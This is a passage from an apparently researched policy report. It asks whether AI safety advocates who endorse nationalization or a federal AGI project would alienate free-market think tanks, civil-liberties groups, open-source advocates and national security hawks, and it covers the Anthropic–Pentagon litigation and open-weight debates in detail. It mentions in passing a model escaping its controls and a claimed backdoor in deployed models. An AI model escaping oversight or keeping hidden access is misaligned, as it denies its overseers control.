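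This last point is much weaker against a research programme whose models predict the properties of materials. The centre-right American Action Forum's *The Genesis Blunder* nevertheless attacks the Genesis Mission, a programme of this kind, as "government-centric, top-down", because officials would allocate capital and micromanage decisions that private companies make better. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) called for a federal effort, arguing that the normal channels of government were too slow. It is a single post, written well before anyone in Washington was negotiating over shares, but it suggests that some right-of-centre writers will accept a federal project if its purpose is safety and the need seems urgent.

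These groups dislike legal compulsion for the same reasons they dislike public ownership. R Street accuses Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, of threatening broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked, although the government owns no shares in those broadcasters. Huddleston and DeHaven complain about the export controls that the administration suddenly imposed on two Anthropic models in June, after which Anthropic suspended access for every user. So an advocate who rejected public ownership but supported broad emergency powers over model releases would still face their opposition.

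### How much cooperation is there to lose?

Senator Rand Paul sided with safety advocates against the moratorium on state AI laws, but the think tanks mostly want states to have less power over AI. Thierer warned a House subcommittee that "excessive state and local mandates" were squeezing American developers. *Welcome to the Machine*, by CEI's Crews (2026), lists overriding state over-regulation among its practical reforms, and Huddleston and DeHaven want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. These organisations were therefore closer to the losing side when the moratorium failed, which was the safety movement's biggest victory in Congress.

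They have also disputed the danger. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) treated warnings about AI as a "technopanic", an intense public reaction to a new technology. Crews thinks plans for AI "alignment", which normally means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, are mostly a cover for entangling business with government. He objects to federally backed testbeds, standards boards and a larger role for federal technical bodies, which are among the mildest things a safety group could ask for.

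The disagreement over licensing is just as clear. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* cites the view of Hugging Face's founder that requiring federal permission to train a model is like requiring a licence to write code.

Liability is a more promising area for agreement. The same essay argues that civil courts can be trusted to assign responsibility for new kinds of harm. Crews wants insurance and contracts to contain risk, and he would limit the protection from lawsuits that federal agencies give their AI contractors. Neither writer endorses a new liability law, and both might oppose one. But they share some common ground with safety groups that want developers to pay for the damage they cause, and those groups could lose it by proposing public ownership.

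Cato looks like the most approachable of the three. Huddleston and DeHaven reject government ownership but accept transparent, voluntary frameworks for AI that address "legitimate safety and security concerns". Cato has also backed Anthropic's free-speech arguments against the Pentagon in court. Safety groups usually want binding rules, so they and Cato agree only partly at best.

Some individuals are more open to safety advocates than their organisations' general outlook suggests. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, describes himself as a libertarian "in most ways that matter for policy" in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026). He is sceptical of existential risk and opposes pauses and bans, but he considers AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* treats him as the main example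 of the dilemmas AI creates for free-market Republicans. A safety group could plausibly work with someone like Ball on a narrow biosecurity measure. That would probably be harder if the group had endorsed a federal AGI project, because he would have to explain the association to his own side.

Donors may behave differently from think tanks because they can have money at stake. A donor who holds shares in AI companies would lose heavily under Sanders's levy but could profit from a federal project that hired those companies as contractors. Such a donor might tolerate the project and spend large sums to defeat the levy. Donors can also withdraw support without announcing it, so a safety group might not learn why its bill had lost a sponsor.

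Elected Republicans don't reliably follow the think tanks, as Trump's interest in equity stakes shows. The Washington Examiner commentary *Why both parties must step back to let AI innovate* calls his plan and Sanders's "two sides of the same anti-capitalist coin". Safety advocates would find it hard to keep the support of a senator such as Paul, who objects to federal power on principle. A senator who mainly follows the president might not object to a public stake if the president proposed it.

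Conservative voters could be even more receptive. In the post that Gizmodo reproduces, Sacks conceded that Sanders's idea resonates "with many on the right". He blamed this on the heads of AI companies, who had talked up the technology's dangers and predicted mass job losses. This is one opponent's impression, and he used it to criticise the companies, but it was awkward for him to admit.

### Would an endorsement weaken moderate proposals?

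Safety advocates who favour state control can reasonably reply that free-market groups already oppose most safety regulation. If R Street and CEI will fight licensing, state laws and federal standards anyway, advocates lose almost nothing by angering them over nationalization. This reply seems mostly right about help from the think tanks themselves.

But think tanks also influence undecided legislators, and they often warn that safety rules lead to central planning. Crews subtitled his report "How Schemes to Control AI Are Progressive Tools to Control Society". R Street classes both global bans on AI development and nationalization as "extreme" proposals. If a leading safety group endorsed state control, think tanks would have better evidence for this warning than they have had so far.

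Suppose a Republican senator is considering a bill that requires developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. An opponent of the bill tells her that testing will lead to licensing, and licensing to a government takeover. At present, the bill's supporters can answer that the safety groups behind it have never asked for a takeover. If one of those groups had endorsed nationalization, supporters would have to argue instead that the bill is separate from that group's larger aim. Even if the senator believed them, her opponents could quote the endorsement against her in a primary, so the same bill could lose her vote.

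Nobody appears to have measured this effect for AI, but there is good reason to think it might be small, because opponents already make accusations of state control without any endorsement to point to. The Daily Economy described Trump's plan for a single federal AI standard as a first step toward "nationalizing the evolution of intelligence itself". Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers critics of Plan A, a proposal under which the US and China would each know where all the AI chips are. Several of those critics had called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". People who say this about chip tracking will say it about almost any proposal, and legislators may already discount it.

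The damage therefore depends on how many legislators who now dismiss the accusation would start to take it seriously. That number is probably larger for an endorsement by a well-known group that drafts bills than for one by a blogger or an academic. It is probably also larger for nationalization than for a small passive fund, which Republicans have heard their own president discuss.

The debate over ownership may even give moderate proposals a little help. While arguing against government stakes, R Street said that there were "far more sensible ways" to deal with concerns about AI, such as generally applicable regulations. A safety group could quote that sentence in support of a testing bill, but it probably wouldn't help much, because the same essay counts licensing and compliance mandates among the harms of nationalization.

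## Would civil-liberties groups oppose a government-run AI effort?

In 2026 the Cato Institute defended Anthropic in court alongside the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed its own brief on the same side. Neither EFF nor the ACLU appears to have taken a position on nationalizing AI companies, so this case is the best guide to how they would respond. It suggests they would oppose any government-run project that could analyse Americans' personal data without strict legal limits. They might tolerate a project with such limits, but they would be hard to convince because they have seen similar limits fail.

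### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The defence department's terms allowed uses forbidden to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department did not regard these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

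That autumn the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act. He added that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

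Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the department issued formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
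| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence procurement | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Position in late November | No longer in force; the government had said it would appeal | In force; Anthropic had asked for a rehearing |

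In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company's speech, and had denied it the process that the Fifth Amendment requires. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the statute. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, which relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after deployment. The government later backed away from that claim. Officials had also kept negotiating for a contract immediately after the designation, which Lin thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She accepted that the department could choose whichever AI vendor it liked, so her ruling protects a company from punishment for refusing but does not entitle it to keep the contract.

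The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The majority did not require hostile intent. It also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic later fixed those problems. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government may now be able to use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

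On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

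### What the groups argued

The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which campaigns on digital rights, wrote mainly about surveillance. Their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the attached friend-of-the-court brief describe how much data on Americans the government already buys from commercial brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency admitted in 2021 that it had been buying location data from US smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data. The military also obtained location records from a company that collected them through ordinary phone apps, including a popular Muslim prayer app.

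The ACLU and CDT argue that AI could put names to anonymous phone trails, combine them with web-browsing records and social media posts, and work out where people worship and whom they associate with. It could do this for huge numbers of people at once, whereas human analysts could never get through most of the material.

They argue that a promise to use AI only lawfully would not prevent this, because the law allows so much. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what agencies can demand from communications providers, but it doesn't apply to data brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of a phone's location history, but the Defense Intelligence Agency considers that decision too narrow to cover data it buys. Even when a law does apply, the government can interpret it so broadly that it restricts very little. For nearly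 a decade, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of virtually every American phone call under a statute that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation.

In the California case, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, joined EFF, Cato, the tech-industry coalition Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association in a brief that instead focuses mostly on speech. FIRE (2026) and its partners argue that Claude's safeguards express the values of the people who built it, so forcing Anthropic to remove them would be compelled speech, much like forcing a newspaper to print an article. They also argue that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. Lin agreed about the retaliation. But according to EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), she left open whether a company's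 choices about how customers may use its technology are protected speech.

### How far the agreement went

*Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) also lists former military leaders, Catholic theologians, a federal employees' union, and staff from Google and OpenAI among Anthropic's supporters. AI safety advocates could take some encouragement from seeing people who seldom work together support a company known for its concern with safety. But these supporters were united by their opposition to the government coercing an AI developer. An advocate of state control would be asking them to accept more of the government power they had just opposed in court.

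These groups didn't endorse AI safety policy in general. The ACLU and CDT called Anthropic's commitment to guardrails "laudable", but were discussing surveillance and explicitly set autonomous weapons aside. They also noted reports that Anthropic had not objected to the use of its tools on data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' communications. EFF declined to call Anthropic "morally unimpeachable". Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and two other groups supported neither side, and accused the Pentagon and Anthropic of jointly committing war crimes in Iran. Those four would presumably object to a military AI project whether the developer was public or private.

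FIRE's argument about compelled speech could also hinder safety regulation. If a model's safeguards are protected expression, a law requiring a developer to add safeguards may raise the same problem as an order to remove them. The joint brief quotes a law review article by Gilad Abiri, who writes that making AI companies train models on specified principles "could be viewed as a form of compelled speech". Neither Abiri's sentence nor the brief is about rules against catastrophic risk, and a court might well treat a duty to test models differently from a duty to change what they say. Still, some of those who defended Anthropic's guardrails might oppose a law requiring them.

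The groups did not reject all public control of AI, either. Neither of the two briefs discusses who should own AI developers. FIRE's brief does not warn about a government monopoly on advanced AI, though it cites an essay in which FIRE's head, Greg Lukianoff, argues for a "separation of power and truth". FIRE does not appear to have applied that principle to ownership, so how it would do so is a guess. The principle would give FIRE a reason to oppose a government that ran the only advanced model, since people increasingly rely on such models to find and interpret information. FIRE would probably worry less about a single public model among many private ones.

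### What state ownership would change

Suppose an official wants an AI model to search Americans' location data for people who attended a protest. A private developer can refuse, explain why in public, and sue if the government punishes it. The head of a state-owned developer would probably answer to the same president as the official. That person could object privately or resign, but a government agency has no free-speech rights against the government, so the agency could not bring the claim that Anthropic won in California. Staff could refuse an illegal order, but the ACLU and CDT point out that much of this surveillance is legal or the executive branch says it is. The "all lawful uses" standard that Anthropic rejected would become the default unless Congress wrote a stricter one.

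A private company's refusal is already a fairly weak protection. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. The Pentagon also reached terms with OpenAI, as Microsoft pointed out in its brief. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, fewer companies may be willing to refuse. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

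But the refusal made the dispute public. Amodei published his reasons, journalists covered them, and a judge examined the government's evidence. Inside a federal AGI project, the same disagreement would probably have stayed classified.

Some forms of state control would still let AI companies refuse government requests. A company with a passive government shareholder could refuse, and one under a legal order could at least challenge the order in court. But a federal project that built its own models would make private refusals largely irrelevant, because officials would no longer need to ask the companies.

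Secrecy would make abuses harder to detect and challenge. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, government lawyers secretly approved the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, and the public saw their reasoning only years later. The ACLU and CDT say that when people sue over surveillance, the government argues that they cannot show it watched them and, if that fails, that the case would expose state secrets. FIRE and its partners add that even a judge on the special court that oversees some surveillance programmes struggled to get full accounts of them.

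These obstacles already apply to surveillance that uses a private company's model. A federal AGI project could extend the secrecy to development itself, and officials might classify safety test results or reports of a model escaping its controls. Safety advocates would have their own reasons to object. But an unclassified civilian project could be more open than a private lab, because public agencies generally have to answer records requests and questions from Congress, while companies can keep trade secrets.

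State ownership would also bring some new protections. The Constitution mostly restrains the government rather than private companies. If a private developer closes a customer's account because they criticised the president, the customer usually has no constitutional claim. A public developer would have to respect free speech and due process, so the same customer might win in court. But users would also lose some privacy. An agency may now need a subpoena or warrant to get a user's records from a company, whereas a public developer would already hold them. The government would probably also have wide freedom to decide what its own model says, just as it decides what to publish on its own websites.

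A small government shareholding would probably not make a company part of the government for these purposes, but full ownership with a board appointed by the president probably would. This is inference from general constitutional principles, since no court appears to have considered a state-owned AI developer.

### Could legal limits satisfy these groups?

A supporter of state control could reply that a democracy can restrain its own agencies. Congress could require a warrant before a government developer analysed Americans' data in bulk, put it under civilian leadership, and let courts enforce the rules. The public could then rely on the law instead of a company's terms of service.

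The groups' statements partly support this reply. EFF objects to leaving privacy to closed-door negotiations between the military and an AI company, or to "the whims of private companies". The ACLU and CDT called for a lasting legislative solution when they announced their brief. They support the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bipartisan bill that would stop the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. FIRE and its partners defended company guardrails as reasonable "absent meaningful changes" to national security law and judicial oversight. They all seem to see a company's refusal as a stopgap for protections that Congress has failed to provide.

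But they want those protections no matter who builds the AI, and none of them has offered to accept public ownership in return. The history the ACLU and CDT describe also shows how much a statute would have to cover. A ban on buying personal data would achieve little if officials could secretly interpret it as permitting most purchases, so the government would have to publish its legal interpretations. Publication wouldn't help people who couldn't get into court, so Congress would also have to make it easier to sue and harder for the government to claim state secrets.

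Civilian leadership is probably the safeguard that would reassure civil-liberties groups least. The ACLU and CDT criticise the Department of Homeland Security, the Internal Revenue Service and the FBI, as well as the Pentagon, for buying Americans' data. They also object to the State Department's use of AI to search social media for people with "alleged terrorist sympathies". Moving a project out of the Department of War would reduce its connection to weapons but would not resolve the concern about surveillance.

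The Anthropic rulings give mixed evidence about whether courts would defer to the government on national security. Lin checked the government's national security claim against the government's own records and rejected it. The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. It refused in April to suspend the designation and was reluctant to take on "judicial management of how, and through whom" the department obtains AI during a war. A federal AGI project would probably rely on similar national security arguments, and judges who deferred to the government in a dispute over a supplier might defer again.

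The order of advocates' requests could therefore matter. A safety group could campaign first for surveillance limits, which the ACLU, CDT and EFF already want, and raise public ownership after Congress had passed those limits. If it asked for the federal project first and promised safeguards later, these groups would have good reason to doubt that the safeguards would follow.

The risk of losing civil-liberties groups as allies would also depend on what the project did. They would have little reason to oppose a public research programme that used no personal data, and a passive public fund raises few of the concerns in their briefs. Nearly all of these groups would probably oppose a military-run AGI project.

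Even then, the two sides might work together on other issues. Civil-liberties groups often choose partners case by case, as FIRE and EFF did when they joined Cato and a tech-industry coalition to defend Anthropic. EPIC, for example, could fight a federal project that a safety group supports and still work with that group to protect state AI laws. Working together would be harder if the government punished another developer for refusing a surveillance request and the safety group said nothing because it hoped to influence the federal project.

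## Where would open-source advocates stand?

Open-source advocates agree that people outside a few companies should be able to run and modify advanced AI models, but for different reasons. Some run businesses that depend on open weights, some want to study how models work, and some want AI to be a public service. A secret federal project would alienate most of them, while a public laboratory that published its work could attract many of them. No major safety group has put either idea to them, so we have to infer their likely reactions from what they have said about openness and from a 2024 fight over a California bill.

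### Companies, researchers and public AI advocates

On 24 July 2026, 25 organisations published an open letter supporting open weights. The first signatories, listed in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), include the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, Meta, and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's updated copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They want businesses to be able to adapt a good model without training one from scratch or depending on a single supplier. Ramaswamy and Perault of Andreessen Horowitz predict in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (2026) that startups and researchers around the world will mostly build on open tools because they are cheap and easy to modify.

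The companies are not all equally committed. OpenAI and Google signed the letter but keep their best models closed. Anthropic did not sign.

Researchers often need more than a model's weights. With the weights alone, they can test a model but can't retrain it to find out what caused a behaviour. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* distinguishes these open-weight models from true open-source models, whose developers also publish the training data and code. The ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) campaigns for open American models, partly on the grounds that fundamental research depends on them. Its supporters include the head of Hugging Face, so the research and company camps overlap.

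Public AI advocates want governments to provide AI, or parts of it, as a public good. The Economic Security Project, a progressive group, has promoted papers on the idea from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre. This aim depends less on openness, since a government could offer everyone a free chatbot without publishing its weights.

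### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties. The state attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

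Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, Y Combinator organised a letter from startup founders, and Meta objected that it would discourage open releases. Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes open models, wrote to Wiener with concerns. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot shut down other people's copies or stop people from removing safeguards. Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, and made anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model responsible for the result. But the original developer could still have been liable for harm from cheaper modifications. Small developers were exempt, but they feared that large companies would stop publishing the models that small developers built on.

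Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement and creates no new liability for catastrophic harm. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step.

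SB 1047 was ordinary regulation and still provoked this much opposition, so state control over releases would almost certainly provoke more. But SB 53 kept SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Public AI advocates had also helped the safety movement, as a Californian affiliate of the Economic Security Project was another of SB 1047's sponsors.

### How a secret federal project would threaten openness

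A secret federal AGI project would probably come into conflict with open-source advocates gradually. Officials would first classify the project's methods so that foreign governments couldn't copy them. Outside researchers then couldn't reproduce its results or check its safety claims. Startups would hardly notice, because they could keep using models from elsewhere.

The project would also have to guard its weights, since a thief who copied them would get the model without paying to train it. Open-source developers would lose nothing from this if the project worked alongside private companies, which already guard their best models. But Meta and Google also publish some models, and they would probably stop if the project absorbed them.

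The conflict would become much worse if the government limited rival training runs. It would have to do so if the project was meant to end competition between developers, because otherwise another lab could build a similar system and publish it. Officials might require a licence for training runs above a certain size. Most open-source developers train models far too small to need one, but many build on large models that others trained, and they would suffer as the available ones went out of date.

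Copies of open-weight models already in circulation would remain. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A government that wanted a longer lead would be under pressure to restrict open-weight models. Informal requests can work on large companies. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes the White House influencing an Anthropic release without specific legal authority, because the company had reason to avoid worse relations. Such requests would not work on thousands of people who have already downloaded a model. Export controls can still help, but only at certain chokepoints, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*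 (Khawam, 2026). Officials could press hosting sites to remove a model or forbid cloud companies to run it. To find copies on private machines, they would have to search them, and civil-liberties groups would join open-source advocates in objecting.

The export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed this problem on a small scale. Barczentewicz, in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, tried an open Chinese model at the time and guessed that it was five or six months behind the restricted ones. This is one user's impression, but it suggests that controlling only American developers would gain a government little time.

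A secret project might never limit its rivals. If it only protected its own work, many companies could tolerate it, and some would want its contracts. Palantir, a defence contractor, was among the first signatories of the July letter.

### The dispute over open weights in late 2026

By late 2026, politicians in Washington were arguing less about whether AI models' weights should be open than about whose open weights Americans should use. The most capable open models are mostly Chinese, and American companies use them because they are cheap and nearly as good as closed ones. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July the American and Chinese governments both signalled they might restrict open models. The Trump administration threatened Chinese developers, while Beijing considered limiting exports.

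The US government treated American open models more gently. In August the White House gave companies a framework for voluntary government testing of models before release. According to US media reports summarised in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), it covered only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, although officials might add open models if they improved enough. From a safety advocate's point of view this is the wrong way round, because a company can withdraw a closed model after a mistake but not an open one. On 1 September a House subcommittee passed a bill directing the Commerce Department to support the adoption of American open models, according to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026).

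The strongest recent evidence for restricting open weights comes from a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, published on 20 November. In September an American frontier developer had found that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Users can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology also called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date.

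The committees' two Republican chairmen proposed a "national American open-weight initiative", with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. They did not conclude that the US should close its own models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they also wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The administration was considering a milder step, requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, and had not gone as far as punishing the Chinese developers, according to CNA's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

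No federal law appears to stop an American company from publishing model weights. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Such an order could prevent a release, but it couldn't recall weights that were already public. A licensing system for weights might also face a free-speech challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any such system either way.

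### Proposals for public AI laboratories

Of the existing proposals, an August 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders on Schneier on Security comes closest to combining nationalization with openness. They think OpenAI and Anthropic may fail as businesses because their models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while open-source and Chinese competitors give similar ones away. If the companies do fail, Schneier and Sanders want the government to split each one in two. Its research would move to something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, and its data centres would operate like public utilities, often under local or regional ownership. Investors would not get a generous payout, and researchers' pay would fall to civil-service levels.

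Schneier and Sanders write that public models "could become open, transparent and responsive" to the public, but they don't promise to publish the weights. They also regard AGI as a fanciful goal, so a safety group that endorsed their plan would be joining people who don't share its main fear. The group might still welcome a laboratory that limited its training runs based on public benefit and had given up the race to AGI.

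In an earlier paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) want the government to own and operate some of the computing, data and models it needs, and to regulate private AI companies somewhat like utilities. They argue that in-house experts would help the government better judge contractors' products. They also worry that a contractor could withhold an essential service because its leaders disagreed with government policy.

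Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, objects in *A critique of the call for public AI* mainly that the government can't hire enough experts, because their skills are worth far more to companies and many would leave. He adds that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation already work successfully with private partners to build national computing systems. Much AI software is also already open source, he says, so the government can help develop it without duplicating the industry. He also asks when a major technology company has ever withheld a critical service over politics.

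Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to drop its limits on military use has weakened that last point, since it is roughly what Sitaraman and Pascal feared. The staffing objection is stronger, and it applies even more to Schneier and Sanders, who would cut researchers' pay. It would matter less if the AI industry had collapsed and researchers had few better offers.

Neither proposal depends on published weights. A government can also value openness for reasons that have little to do with the public. For example, a commentary in Fortune (2026) suggests open-weight models designed for defence, which the military could inspect and modify itself. Such a model might not benefit researchers or startups at all.

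### Whom each version would lose or gain

The table gives estimates of how each group would react if safety advocates endorsed a particular version of state control. These are judgements based on the groups' aims, and none of them has taken a position on the whole list.

| Version of state control | Companies and investors | Researchers | Public AI advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive equity stake | Divided | Little change | Small gain |
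| Orders to withhold models | Loss | Loss | Divided |
| Secret project alongside private labs | Divided, since some want contracts | Loss | Small loss |
| Secret project that limits rivals | Large loss | Large loss | Loss |
| Public laboratory that publishes its models | Divided | Gain | Gain |
| Failed companies turned into public laboratories | Loss | Gain if they publish | Large gain |

A public laboratory would divide the companies because startups would get free models, while developers that sell access to models would face a subsidised competitor.

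Most of these companies give safety advocates little help now, so backing state control would mainly strengthen their opposition. Investors who fought SB 1047 would have a better argument against a federal project that limited rivals than they had against that bill. In an article that the Center for AI Safety quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has already attacked the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an "extreme concentration of power" is safe.

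Losing researchers' support would probably hurt safety advocates more than it first appears. Researchers are few and have little money, but they can independently test companies' safety claims. A secret project would also be hard to reconcile with the Pro-Human AI Declaration's principle against monopolies, which might matter to OpenMined, one of the open-source groups that signed it. Safety advocates would probably gain some support from public AI advocates, but only if the project were civilian and reasonably open. That gain would be modest because some public AI advocates already work with safety groups.

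### Would a public laboratory satisfy safety advocates?

A public laboratory that published the weights of its most capable models would not satisfy safety advocates who fear misuse. Public ownership removes the commercial pressure to release a model early, but someone who wants to build a weapon can misuse a government's weights as easily as a company's. The July letter's signatories argue that open models also help defenders. The Center for AI Safety replies that attackers usually have the advantage. In its example, AI might speed up work on a vaccine after someone released a deadly pathogen, but many people would die before it was ready.

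A laboratory could compromise by publishing only some of its models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes levels of openness, with full release only when credible evidence shows that the risks can be controlled. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that private labs release capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for antitrust protection. A public laboratory could adopt the same schedule and evaluations, and give vetted researchers supervised access to its stronger models, much as the Genesis Mission is meant to open federal data and computing to scientists.

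Many safety advocates could probably accept this, especially for models weaker than those anyone can already download, since publishing these adds little danger. Public AI advocates would have most of what they want. Researchers would be less happy, because supervised access usually doesn't let them retrain a model or share it with colleagues. The arrangement would also face constant political pressure, because legislators who had paid for a laboratory to compete with Chinese open models would want it to publish an equally good model. By September 2026, that meant a model that could write cyberattack tools.

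## Would national security hawks become allies, and on what terms?

National security hawks and AI safety advocates are already allies on chip exports, and no safety group had to endorse state control to make that happen. What an endorsement would add is much less certain. Some hawks want a federal AGI project, mostly so that the United States builds AGI first, while others think such a project would be a mistake. No major safety group has offered hawks a deal over state control, so we can only infer the hawks' terms from the bills they sponsor and the plans they have published.

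### The campaign to restrict chip exports

Training an advanced AI model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Hawks want to keep the best chips away from China's military and AI companies. Many safety advocates want fewer developers to be able to build dangerous systems. The two groups can support the same bill without agreeing on which danger matters more.

Their first big attempt, the GAIN AI Act, failed. The bill, from Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group that works on AI safety in Congress, wrote to the Senate with American Compass, a conservative economic think tank, to support it, according to ARI's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. In October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 to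 pass the annual defence bill with the measure included, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). But David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, had already urged Republican senators to drop it, as Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports. Nvidia lobbied against the measure with the White House's backing, and Congress left it out of the final defence bill.

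In January 2026, however, the administration began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, replacing a policy that presumed refusal. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes how this alarmed security officials in both parties. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that the sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization".

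Congress took up three further bills in 2026.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Banks (R), Warren (D) | Give American customers first claim on advanced chips | Passed the Senate in 2025, dropped from the final defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Rep. Brian Mast (R); Banks and Warren in the Senate | Block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and limit remote access to chips elsewhere | Cleared for the final defence bill |
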